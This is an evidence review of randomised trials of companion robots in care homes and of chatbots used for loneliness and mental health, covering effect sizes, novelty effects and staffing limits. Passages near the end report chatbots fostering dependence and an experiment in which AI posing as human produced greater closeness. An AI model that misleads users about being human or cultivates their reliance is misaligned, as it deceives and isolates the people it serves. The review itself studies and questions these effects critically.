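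In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues assigned 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland, New Zealand, either to the facility's normal activities or to hour-long Paro sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. According to the review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the other residents, who spent the time on crafts, films or bingo.

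This was a fair comparison, since both groups had something sociable to do, but the review lists only 17 people in each group. The residents also met Paro in groups, and more of them joined in conversations about the seal than about the facility's dog. They may have become less lonely because Paro gave them something to discuss with one another, which would be a different benefit from being comforted by a machine.

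### Why researchers randomise whole homes

When everyone in a trial lives in the same building, people in the comparison group can meet the robot in the lounge, or hear about it and feel left out. Either would distort the result. A cluster trial avoids this by assigning whole homes, rather than individual residents, to each group.

Cluster trials are less precise, however. Residents of one home share staff and routines, so their scores tend to be alike, and another resident from the same home adds less information than a resident from a new one. The loss depends on the intracluster correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between homes:

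effective number of residents = actual number ÷ [1 + (residents per home − 1) × intracluster correlation]

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, report on a cluster trial of Paro with 415 residents with dementia in 28 homes in Queensland, Australia, or about 15 residents per home. On a questionnaire about agitation that care staff filled in, residents of the same home scored somewhat alike (the intracluster correlation was 0.068), so the 415 residents provided about as much information as 214 people assigned individually. For most measures taken from films of the residents, the correlation was close to zero, so almost no information was lost. The difference may be because carers who fill in forms for several residents tend to give them similar scores.

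### The same seal, switched off

Moyle and colleagues tested whether the robot's behaviour mattered. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro, a robotic seal, on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Residents in ten other homes had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, which left a plush toy. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, then left the resident alone with it. According to Moyle and colleagues, earlier Paro studies had all had a person encourage the residents, which made it hard to tell how much of any benefit came from that person.

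Coders watched the films and recorded how long residents showed pleasure, agitation and other states. The table gives the differences in the residents' scores over the ten weeks, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

| Outcome from the films | Paro compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care | Paro compared with switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
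| Pleasure | 1.12 higher* | 0.32 higher | 0.79 higher |
| Blank expression | 3.09 lower* | 3.58 lower* | 0.50 higher |
| Improvement in agitation | 3.33 greater* | 2.05 greater | 1.28 greater |

At face value, the switched-off seal produced about 60 per cent of Paro's benefit for agitation, just under 30 per cent of its benefit for pleasure, and all of its benefit for blank expressions. The estimates are imprecise, so the true shares could be very different. On agitation, for example, the results are compatible with Paro being anywhere from 1.66 points worse than the switched-off seal to 4.21 points better.

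Any extra benefit to mood from the robot over the toy was too small to detect with more than 130 residents in each group, though this doesn't prove that the toy is as good. Even compared with usual care, Paro's advantages were small, at 0.12 standard deviations for agitation and 0.20 for pleasure. The staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between the three groups, but many carers did not complete it in week ten.

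Paro clearly outperformed the toy only on engagement. Residents looked at Paro a good deal more (0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it slightly more (0.29). This has some value for people who otherwise spend much of the afternoon sitting, sleeping or wandering, but a resident can watch the robot with interest without feeling comforted by it.

Some of Paro's appeal was novelty. In the first week, residents showed considerably more pleasure with Paro than with the toy. By the fifth week the difference was no longer statistically significant, and five weeks after the last session there was little sign of lasting benefit from either seal. A Paro costs about £5,000, and Moyle and colleagues conclude that a home with limited money could use a soft toy instead. They also conclude that homes should use Paro when staff are busy elsewhere, but not to replace them.

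### Robots that talk

A robot that can hold a conversation might comfort people better than a robot seal, since a resident could tell it what is wrong. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested Pepper, a humanoid robot four feet tall, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. One version chose topics using knowledge of the resident's culture, and another used a more limited, generic set of topics. A third group had no robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to it, listen to music, play games or call their families.

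Only 33 residents completed the trial. On a 100-point scale of emotional wellbeing, the 12 people with the culturally adapted robot rose from 83.0 to 89.3, while the 10 people without a robot fell from 82.8 to 67.6. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but about 70 per cent of it came from the fall in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have felt worse because they wanted a robot and saw others get one. If so, part of the difference was due to disappointment, which a cluster trial might have avoided.

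Of 12 comparisons between that version of the robot and usual care, only the one for wellbeing was statistically significant. Loneliness fell slightly with both robots and rose slightly without one, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The trial excluded people with severe dementia, so it provides little evidence about many of the residents who might cry at night.

*Effects of a Humanoid Companion Robot on Dementia Symptoms and Caregiver Distress* (Tan, Lou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the robot Kabochan with 103 residents with dementia in seven Hong Kong care facilities. After an eight-week baseline period, 52 residents had the robot for eight weeks, went without it for eight, then had it again for eight. The other 51 received usual care throughout. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression, quality of life or cognition at any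 stage.

When they removed the robot, however, the residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include anxiety, delusions and agitation, became more severe. One explanation is that Kabochan had been helping. Another is that losing it upset people who had grown used to it, in which case the worsening overstates how much the robot had helped. A care home that introduces a robot should have a plan for when it breaks.

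In pooled trials, the evidence for talking robots looks weaker than the evidence for robotic pets. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled two trials of robotic pets and found a large reduction in loneliness (1.17 standard deviations), but found almost no reduction in two trials of conversational robots (0.08). Four trials are too few to settle the matter, and one of the conversational trials involved younger people with mental health problems. The CARESSES and Hong Kong robots also date from before chatbots could follow an open-ended conversation well, so it is unclear from these trials whether Pepper would do better or worse with a current language model.

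### Cats and dogs in the pandemic

Of the care-home trials, one using cheaper robot pets had the most striking result, though it ran under difficult conditions. In January 2020, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues gave a robotic cat and dog to each of four homes in Cornwall, England (*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, 2022). Four other homes continued as usual for the first four months. Staff decided when to use the pets and with whom. Some residents had a pet for 15 minutes, while others kept one with them day and night.

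Two months into the trial, COVID-19 shut the homes to visitors. By May, neuropsychiatric symptoms had fallen by 9.6 points on a 120-point scale in the homes with robot pets and risen by 2.8 points in the comparison homes. Anxiety, depression and apathy improved relative to the comparison homes, but agitation, communication and challenging behaviour did not differ significantly. Staff said the pets were especially useful to residents isolated in their rooms.

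The staff who rated the symptoms knew which homes had robot pets, and may have seen the improvement they hoped for. Bradwell and colleagues also used a statistical test that treated residents as independent, even though they were grouped into homes. With only four homes in each group, one unusually good or bad home could change the result considerably.

Deaths also made the comparison harder. Of the residents whose data the researchers had permission to collect, 15 of 41 died in the homes with robot pets, compared with 5 of 42 in the other homes. The researchers' enquiries suggested that the robots did not cause the deaths. But the researchers could compare only the survivors, and survivors of a severe outbreak may differ from survivors of a mild one. They also meant to measure loneliness, but too few residents answered the questions.

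By eight months, all the homes had robot pets, and staff judged that 46 of the 54 residents who had interacted with one had benefited. Bradwell and colleagues argue that the continued use counts against a novelty effect. This conflicts with what Moyle and colleagues saw, but both could be right. Staff who give their home's two pets to the residents who like them best will see more lasting interest than researchers who bring a robot seal to everyone on a timetable.

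### What the reviews found

Because these trials are small, reviewers combine their results to get a more precise estimate. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Social Robots on Depression and Loneliness for Older Residents*, pooled eight randomised trials in long-term care. They found large, significant reductions in both depression and loneliness, and recommended that homes make robots part of daily care. Longer programmes had more effect on depression, and group activities worked better than individual ones.

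Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reached a much more cautious conclusion from 34 trials with 2,476 participants. They pooled seven trials for depression and found a small benefit of 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.49, so it could be due to chance. Results for agitation, quality of life and four other outcomes were similarly uncertain, except for neuropsychiatric symptoms, where the benefit was 0.44. That finding came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it statistically non-significant. They also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between a moderate worsening and a very large improvement.

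The reviewers judged none of the 34 trials to be at low risk of bias. Thirty raised some concerns and four were at high risk, partly because residents can tell whether they have a robot. In one influential trial of Paro, the table seemed to show anxiety and depression scores going up, although the conclusion described an improvement. Without that trial, the pooled benefit for depression fell to 0.08.

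Kim and Jeon's estimate for depression isn't specific to care homes either, because it includes trials with children, and they did not pool results for loneliness. But their method handles small numbers of varied trials better than older methods do, and they argue that the evidence is more limited than earlier reviews suggested. The large effects that Yen and colleagues reported are therefore a weak basis for buying robots. Effects that large should also have been visible in the larger individual trials, but the Hong Kong trial found no difference in depression among 103 residents.

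There is particularly little evidence on loneliness. In its introduction, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, a report of a Japanese trial, identifies only three randomised trials in care facilities that measured it.

### The person who brings the robot

A resident with a robot gets the machine's behaviour, an object to hold and, usually, a visit from somebody who brings it. The Queensland trial separates the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effects of the object and the visit. It can't separate the effect of the toy from that of the visit, because the homes with usual care had neither. Some of the benefit in the table that seems to come from a soft toy may come from a friendly person visiting three afternoons a week with something to show the resident.

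In an 18-month study described in *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, 30 residents had individual sessions with either Paro or a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to Paro, but both groups interacted more with staff, apparently because either object gave residents and carers something to talk about.

Evidence that staff involvement helps comes mostly from comparing different trials. In a Norwegian trial included in Kim and Jeon's review, residents who took part in group activities with Paro had less depression and agitation than the comparison group at follow-up. Moyle and colleagues, whose residents were alone with Paro, found much less benefit. Jin also concludes, in *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, that robots work best with carers involved and in structured sessions. But group sessions add the company of other residents as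 well as a carer, so these comparisons can't show which helped. To find out, researchers would need to give one group a nurse-led session with a working robot and another the same session with a toy or no object.

Paro may still have some effect when caregivers are less involved. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one self-directed session a week with three among 85 people with dementia in six group homes. Symptoms improved more with three sessions, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the trial had no group without the robot.

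The trial closest to a direct comparison between a robot and a human visitor took place in a hospital. Bradwell and colleagues describe this 2018 trial by Wexler and colleagues, in which 80 older patients had a robotic cat or dog for their whole stay and 80 others had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Patients with a robotic pet were less lonely, had less delirium and fell less often, but the two groups did not differ in depression. Supporters of companionship designs can reasonably cite this result even though the robot stayed all night and the student left after 15 minutes, because hospitals and care homes often face a similar choice.

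As first registered, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) was going to compare three groups of older people in long-term care. One group would spend time with LOVOT, a small wheeled robot, while it moved around and started interactions. The second would have the same robot sitting still and responding only to touch, and the third would have no robot.

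The design then changed. The later registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, describes a trial with 100 people at a community centre in Fuzhou, China, that compares a personalised robot with a standard one and with usual care. No results appear to have been published. The new design won't show how much a robot's activity matters, because it no longer includes the quiet robot.

### Residents who disliked the robots

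Average results can hide residents who don't want to interact with a robot. In Cornwall, 22 residents never interacted with the robot pets, and staff diaries and interviews recorded 11 instances of dislike. Some staff called the pets infantilising, and some residents became possessive or jealous. Residents who took no interest tended to be more sociable and to prefer games and other people.

Moyle and colleagues saw slightly more anger in the first weeks among residents given either seal. In their films, the anger seemed to come from a few people and not to be directed at the seal. Some were annoyed when an activity was interrupted, some when other residents kept handling the seal, and others when it was taken away.

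Trials probably understate dislike of robots, because people who object to them tend not to take part. Tiredness was the most common reason residents gave for declining to join CARESSES, but three were against robots in care homes and five had no interest in the project. The Spanish trial *Social robots in advanced dementia* excluded anyone who was afraid of the robot, so its results apply only to homes that also check for fear first.

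It is hard to predict who will benefit. In Cornwall, residents who used the pets had more severe dementia than those who didn't, possibly because staff gave the pets to the most impaired residents first during the pandemic. But the review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro.

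Sharkey and Sharkey reply to the deception argument that people can enjoy a robot seal while knowing what it is. Severe dementia also weakens this reply. In Cornwall, staff often described residents who thought the pets were real, and some residents tried to feed them. A resident who tries to feed a robotic cat may well be deceived, though having it on her lap may also calm her.

### ElliQ and people's own reports

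Supporters of companion robots most often quote a figure from private homes. ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, starts conversations with older people who live at home. The New York State Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents in 2022 and announced in 2023 that the robot had produced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users.

This result is far better than any from a trial, but it relies on users' own reports and has no comparison group. People may accept a robot when they are at their loneliest, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. Users who dislike the robot can stop using it and never answer the survey, and those who keep it may answer generously because it was a gift. A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without knowing whether nearly everyone felt a little less lonely or a few people felt much better.

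Scores can change a lot without a robot. In CARESSES, the group of ten people receiving usual care lost 15 points of emotional wellbeing in two weeks. If they had been given a device and surveyed without a comparison group, the device would have looked harmful, or excellent if their scores had risen by 15 points for unrelated reasons.

*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies of robots and loneliness in older people and found larger effects in studies with control groups than in those without. It also found larger effects in institutions than among people living independently, so results from care homes may not apply to ElliQ's users, or the reverse.

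Some studies in private homes included a comparison group. In one, described in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, 30 older people living alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 did not. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The same review reports that changes among users of Hyodol, a South Korean companion doll, were not statistically significant. ElliQ may well help some of its users, but to estimate fairly how much, the agency would need to give some applicants the robot several months later than others and compare the two groups before the later group receives it.

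### The comparison nobody has made

None of these trials compared a robot that gives comfort with a system that calls a carer. Kim and Jeon's review included trials that compared robots with standard care, another activity, a switched-off robot or toy, or a waiting list, and it describes no comparison with an alert system. A home choosing between a companion robot and a night sensor therefore has no direct evidence about which would leave its residents less distressed.

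For *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Murayama and Takase (2025) assigned 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo either to a control group or to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small robot that works partly by helping its owner talk with human operators or relatives. The trial had only one robot group, so it can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of talking with people through it.

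The trials also did not test whether a robot can comfort someone during a crisis. Residents in Queensland had the seal on fixed afternoons, whether or not they were upset, and the main outcomes were averages over weeks. A robot could settle a resident crying at night without changing those averages, or make afternoons more pleasant without being any help at night.

The Cornwall trial was the only one in which carers routinely chose when to give residents a robot. On the 109 days for which they recorded their reasons, they mentioned anxiety 33 times and agitation 31 times, though they mentioned entertainment more often. When the reason was anxiety or agitation, a carer had usually noticed that the resident was upset, decided that a robotic cat might help and taken it to her. The robot was helping a human to give comfort, which is closer to what supporters of passing distress to human carers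 want than to a robot on a bedside table that responds on its own.

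## What trials of chatbots found

Few of the robots in the care-home trials could follow a conversation, so the results are a poor guide to what a modern chatbot can do for someone who is unhappy. Trials of chatbots provide some of the missing evidence, and several had hundreds or thousands of participants. But most participants were students or working-age adults, and the researchers usually asked them to chat every day, whether or not anything was wrong.

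### A stranger, a bot or a sentence a day

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) made the most direct comparison between talking to a person and talking to a chatbot. Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 first-semester students, many of whom had just left their friends and families. For two weeks, some students texted another first-year student chosen at random. Others chatted with Sam, a bot the researchers had built to behave like an ideal friend. Sam listened, validated feelings, asked follow-up questions and remembered earlier conversations. A third group wrote one sentence a day about what they had done.

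Loneliness fell by around 9 per cent among the students who texted a peer and by around 2 per cent among those who chatted with the chatbot Sam, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Chatting with Sam was no better for loneliness than writing the daily sentence. However, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

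A language model rated about 2,000 of the daily conversations and scored Sam as much more empathetic than the human partners, so coldness doesn't explain Sam's poor results. The students, however, showed less empathy to Sam than to each other. In an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li suggested that people may need to give support as well as receive it. This fits Routledge's argument about being needed, but the trial didn't vary how much support students could give, so it can't confirm the explanation.

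The researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14 per cent of the students who texted with Sam and 3 per cent of those who journaled. About a third of the peers exchanged contact details. A new acquaintance can introduce someone to other people, which Sam couldn't do.

The trial's limits matter for anyone choosing a design. The paired students were going through the same upheaval at the same university, so they had more in common than most strangers do. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, pointed out that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that a chatbot companion might be worth more to somebody isolated, such as an older adult. Someone who lives alone and is awake at 3 a.m. has neither a student's neighbours to talk to nor a stranger recruited to text her every day.

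### Fifteen minutes and two weeks

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) had reached a much more favourable conclusion from shorter experiments. The researchers built a bot called Jessie on GPT-3 and gave it humanlike features, such as a pause before each reply and a notice that Jessie was typing. According to Knowledge at Wharton, participants felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic version, and the improvement was about as large as after talking to another person. A version that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly, and a deliberately useless one had no effect. The relief therefore depended on how the bot behaved, not just on the novelty of typing to it.

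In a further study, participants talked to the bot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the results were again positive. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* adds that people benefited more than they expected, but that the relief was temporary unless they kept using the bot for longer. However, in a randomised study of 297 people, which Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference, talking to a human reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did.

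Li's results and De Freitas's can both be right, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for a while without reducing their loneliness in the long term. Suppose a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasts two hours. A researcher who asks straight after the chat will find a fall of 10 points. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the fall is 1.25 points, and a researcher who asks the next morning will find no change. Repeating the chat every day for a year would give the same results each day. For loneliness to keep falling, some benefit has to carry over from one day to the next, as it does when two students become friends.

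Li called Sam a "digital painkiller", which is a fair description but not much of a criticism, since people take painkillers for good reasons. If a chatbot calms someone for two hours in the middle of the night, she may get back to sleep, and a trial that measures loneliness on day 15 would not capture that benefit. Measuring loneliness right after a chat has a different weakness, because someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a friendly bot can probably guess what the researchers hope to hear.

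### A month of daily conversation

Trials that lasted three or four weeks found little or no lasting benefit, and the largest found harm.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their relationships with other people. Within the Replika group, people who saw the bot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. This finding is a correlation, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the bot as more or less humanlike.

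Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a warmer chatbot would do more good. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, took an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or British politics.

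Straight after a conversation, people were in a slightly better mood with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, by about 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed their feelings for the month had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

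Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, these people's emotional health was about the same as that of the people in the first trial who had discussed emotional topics every weekday. The daily conversations therefore seem to have been, on average, useless rather than harmful. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

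The French trial was six times as large, with 12,365 participants according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. People in the AI group enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

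This is the strongest evidence so far that talking to AI about personal matters can displace human company. But the participants did so because researchers had asked them to. Many would presumably never have started otherwise, and Bloom's 80-year-old whom nobody visits has no such company to lose. The design also doesn't show how much of the harm came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but thinking about one's problems on a schedule for a month might lower anyone's mood, even without AI. A third group who wrote about their problems in a diary would have helped to separate these effects. Participants could also use any AI tool they liked, which makes it harder to know what kind of conversation caused the harm.

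In another trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for fourteen days became somewhat less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely than that group two weeks after they went back to using AI.

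Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for comfort, and 84 per cent used it most often to get work or other tasks done. Participants said that while they were without it, they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Sparrow and Sparrow similarly worried that robot vacuum cleaners could reduce human contact. However, the participants knew what they had given up and may have made a special effort to see people. If so, the trial measured the benefit of that effort as well as any harm from using AI.

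### What people want afterwards

A chatbot can make people more likely to return to it without changing how lonely they are. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab researchers ran a 28-day trial in which they assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed how the assignment changed participants' preferences.

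Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who said they would choose AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 32 per cent before the trial to 43 per cent afterwards. The share who would choose a human fell from 83 to 72 per cent (people could choose both). Neither figure changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics, so the shift came from the kind of conversation people had, not simply from getting used to ChatGPT.

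The analysis included only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the opening survey, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more. The trial also recorded only what people said they would do, and people who say they would confide in AI may still call their friends. Still, the result is a concern for designs in which AI comforts people before connecting them with someone. If each comforting conversation makes talking to a human slightly less appealing, it becomes harder to get users to call one. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage people to contact others when a conversation turns emotional, but the trial didn't test this.

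Kirk and colleagues found similar signs of attachment. People with a warmer version were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers consider an early sign of dependence. They estimate that this would happen to one additional person for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and to one in every 11 people who had both a warm version and emotional topics. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and very warm versions put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was close to the moderate level.

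Users don't always form this kind of attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Many participants had signed up for paid research and didn't particularly want an AI friend. People who seek out a companion app may react differently.

### Heavy users are lonelier, but why?

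The first results of the OpenAI and MIT trial, published in 2025, attracted attention because participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned what participants talked about and whether they typed or spoke, but not how long they talked, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The finding is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, and it can't show that an extra half-hour a day makes anyone lonelier.

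*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and those who did so were lonelier afterwards. Because the study measured loneliness before chatbot use, earlier loneliness is less likely to explain the whole pattern. But a divorce or a move to another city could cause both chatbot use and loneliness, and no survey can ask about every such event.

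Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and the researchers attribute most of this to their spending less time with people in person. How much someone used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Because the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, they could not tell whether chatbots had displaced friends, as they suggest, or people who had lost friends had turned to chatbots. Almost two thirds of the original sample did not take part in the second survey, so their later wellbeing is unknown.

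The correlations deserve more weight now than they did in 2025, because the French trial and Zhao and colleagues' trial randomly assigned who talked to AI and found effects in the same direction. But the null results from Replika and from Kirk and colleagues suggest that the average effect of a short daily chat is small. The studies of heavy users can't establish whether the effect becomes large for somebody who talks to a companion for hours.

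### The sense of being known

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who studies social connection, offered an explanation for the French results. He told Osmonbekov in August 2026 that talking to a chatbot "doesn't get that sense of being known by another person" and so doesn't create a meaningful connection. His explanation suggests that a person could get good advice and sympathy from a chatbot every night for a month and still feel that nobody knows her.

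Kirk and colleagues asked people every week how connected to the AI and understood by it they felt. These ratings started higher for warm versions of the AI but fell over the month for all versions. They also randomised whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. People easily noticed the difference, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the AI or on their health. This suggests that either remembering earlier conversations is not enough to make people feel known, or feeling known matters less than Epley thinks.

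Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, compared how close people felt to AI and human partners. In the first experiment, 322 people exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers by text with a partner they believed was human, according to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*. Half of them were actually talking to a character generated by AI. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to real humans, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

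AI can produce words that make people feel close to someone, but knowing that no one is there limits the effect. This weakens the hope that a better model will cure loneliness, because people will still know it is a model. It also gives companies a reason to obscure the fact that users are talking to an AI. Sparrow and Sparrow's objection to deception applies fully to a chatbot that comforts its users by misleading them.

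### Therabot and the people behind it

One chatbot has done better at treating depression than others have at keeping people company. A team at Dartmouth College trained the app, Therabot, on conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), the first trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. About half had the app, with daily prompts for the first four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

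After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent in users with depression and 31 per cent in those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in the third group. These percentages include whatever improvement would have happened anyway, but symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list. The team compares the results with those of good outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so that comparison depends on studies of other patients. It is also easy to do better than a waiting list. Sam would have looked better with Li's students if the alternative had been doing nothing. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials give the comparison group something to do.

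If Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it referred the user to human help by showing a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also monitored the conversations. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, or about once for every seven people with the app, though one person may have accounted for several interventions. They also corrected the bot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

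The Therabot trial tested a chatbot together with a team that was ready to step in, so it can't show how patients would have done with the chatbot alone. Heinz said afterwards that no such system was ready to work in mental health without human oversight. People used Therabot more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, so staff have to be available then.

Smaller pilots have needed less intervention. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, which is a long time if the alert is real, and decided that none required them to contact the person. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor students' exchanges with a chatbot but received no alerts. Participants in these pilots were probably less ill than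 Therabot's.

It is unclear whether the benefits last. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found significant short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effects. Most of the trials followed participants for eight weeks or less. Eight weeks of relief from depression is still valuable, and Dartmouth reports that almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment.

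### People with nobody to text

These trials included few of the people for whom supporters make the strongest case, such as isolated older adults. Kirk et al. and Fréget et al. recruited samples meant to represent the general population, in which most people have someone to talk to. An average effect of zero could hide a benefit for the few who don't. De Freitas et al. found some evidence that daily chats helped lonelier people more, but only over a week.

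The nearest thing to a test with older people used an Amazon Echo, a simpler machine than a chatbot. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a University of Nebraska-Lincoln study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used the device for at least half an hour a day. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One man used his to ring a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The study is too small to settle much, but the device helped this man by connecting him with someone else.

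Li's trial strengthens the case for bringing in a person, though it supports introducing people to each other more than it supports alerting carers. The person who reduced loneliness was a fellow student with the same worries, who wrote every day for two weeks. None of these trials tested whether a ten-minute visit from a night nurse would help a crying resident more than a chatbot could. There is decent evidence for using a companionship chatbot on a single bad night, at least for people whose distress is ordinary. Over two weeks or more, none of these trials found that a chatbot's company made people less lonely, and the largest found that it made them lonelier. There is good evidence for offering a therapy chatbot to patients on a waiting list for about two months, provided that the clinic also pays for the staff.

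Supporters of comfort-then-connect would expect this pattern of quick relief from the machine and lasting relief from people, but they still have to show that one leads to the other. A trial could give two groups of lonely people the same chatbot, set one group's version to work steadily towards getting them to call or visit someone, and count how many people each group saw over the following months. Zhao and colleagues have already shown that researchers can measure this.

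## Whether carers have time to respond

Therabot's patients had a team of people ready to step in at any hour, but most escalation relies on whoever is on shift. Even if a sensor recognises crying perfectly, a resident may still have to wait because the only nurse on duty is changing someone's sheets at the other end of the building.

### Who is on duty

In England, the vacancy rate in adult social care fell to 6.2 per cent in 2025/26, the lowest for a decade. About 96,000 posts were still empty on any given day, and the rate was around three times that of the wider economy, according to Peart (2026) in *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead*. *The Care Workers' Charity Responds to Skills for Care's Latest Workforce Report*, from Tomorrow's Care, puts annual staff turnover at 23.6 per cent. Turnover affects the response to distress even when every post is full,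 because a new carer doesn't know, for example, that a resident always cries on her husband's birthday.

A vacancy rate is also a poor measure of whether a home has enough carers at night. It counts the posts that employers have decided to pay for and can't fill, so a home that budgets for one carer overnight and has hired one has no vacancy, however many residents need her. Care England, the providers' association, makes a related complaint in *Social care's improving workforce figures mask a growing concern*, warning that the workforce's position could deteriorate quickly. CQC, the regulator, says in *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* that it has been told care workers leave because they feel overworked and undervalued.

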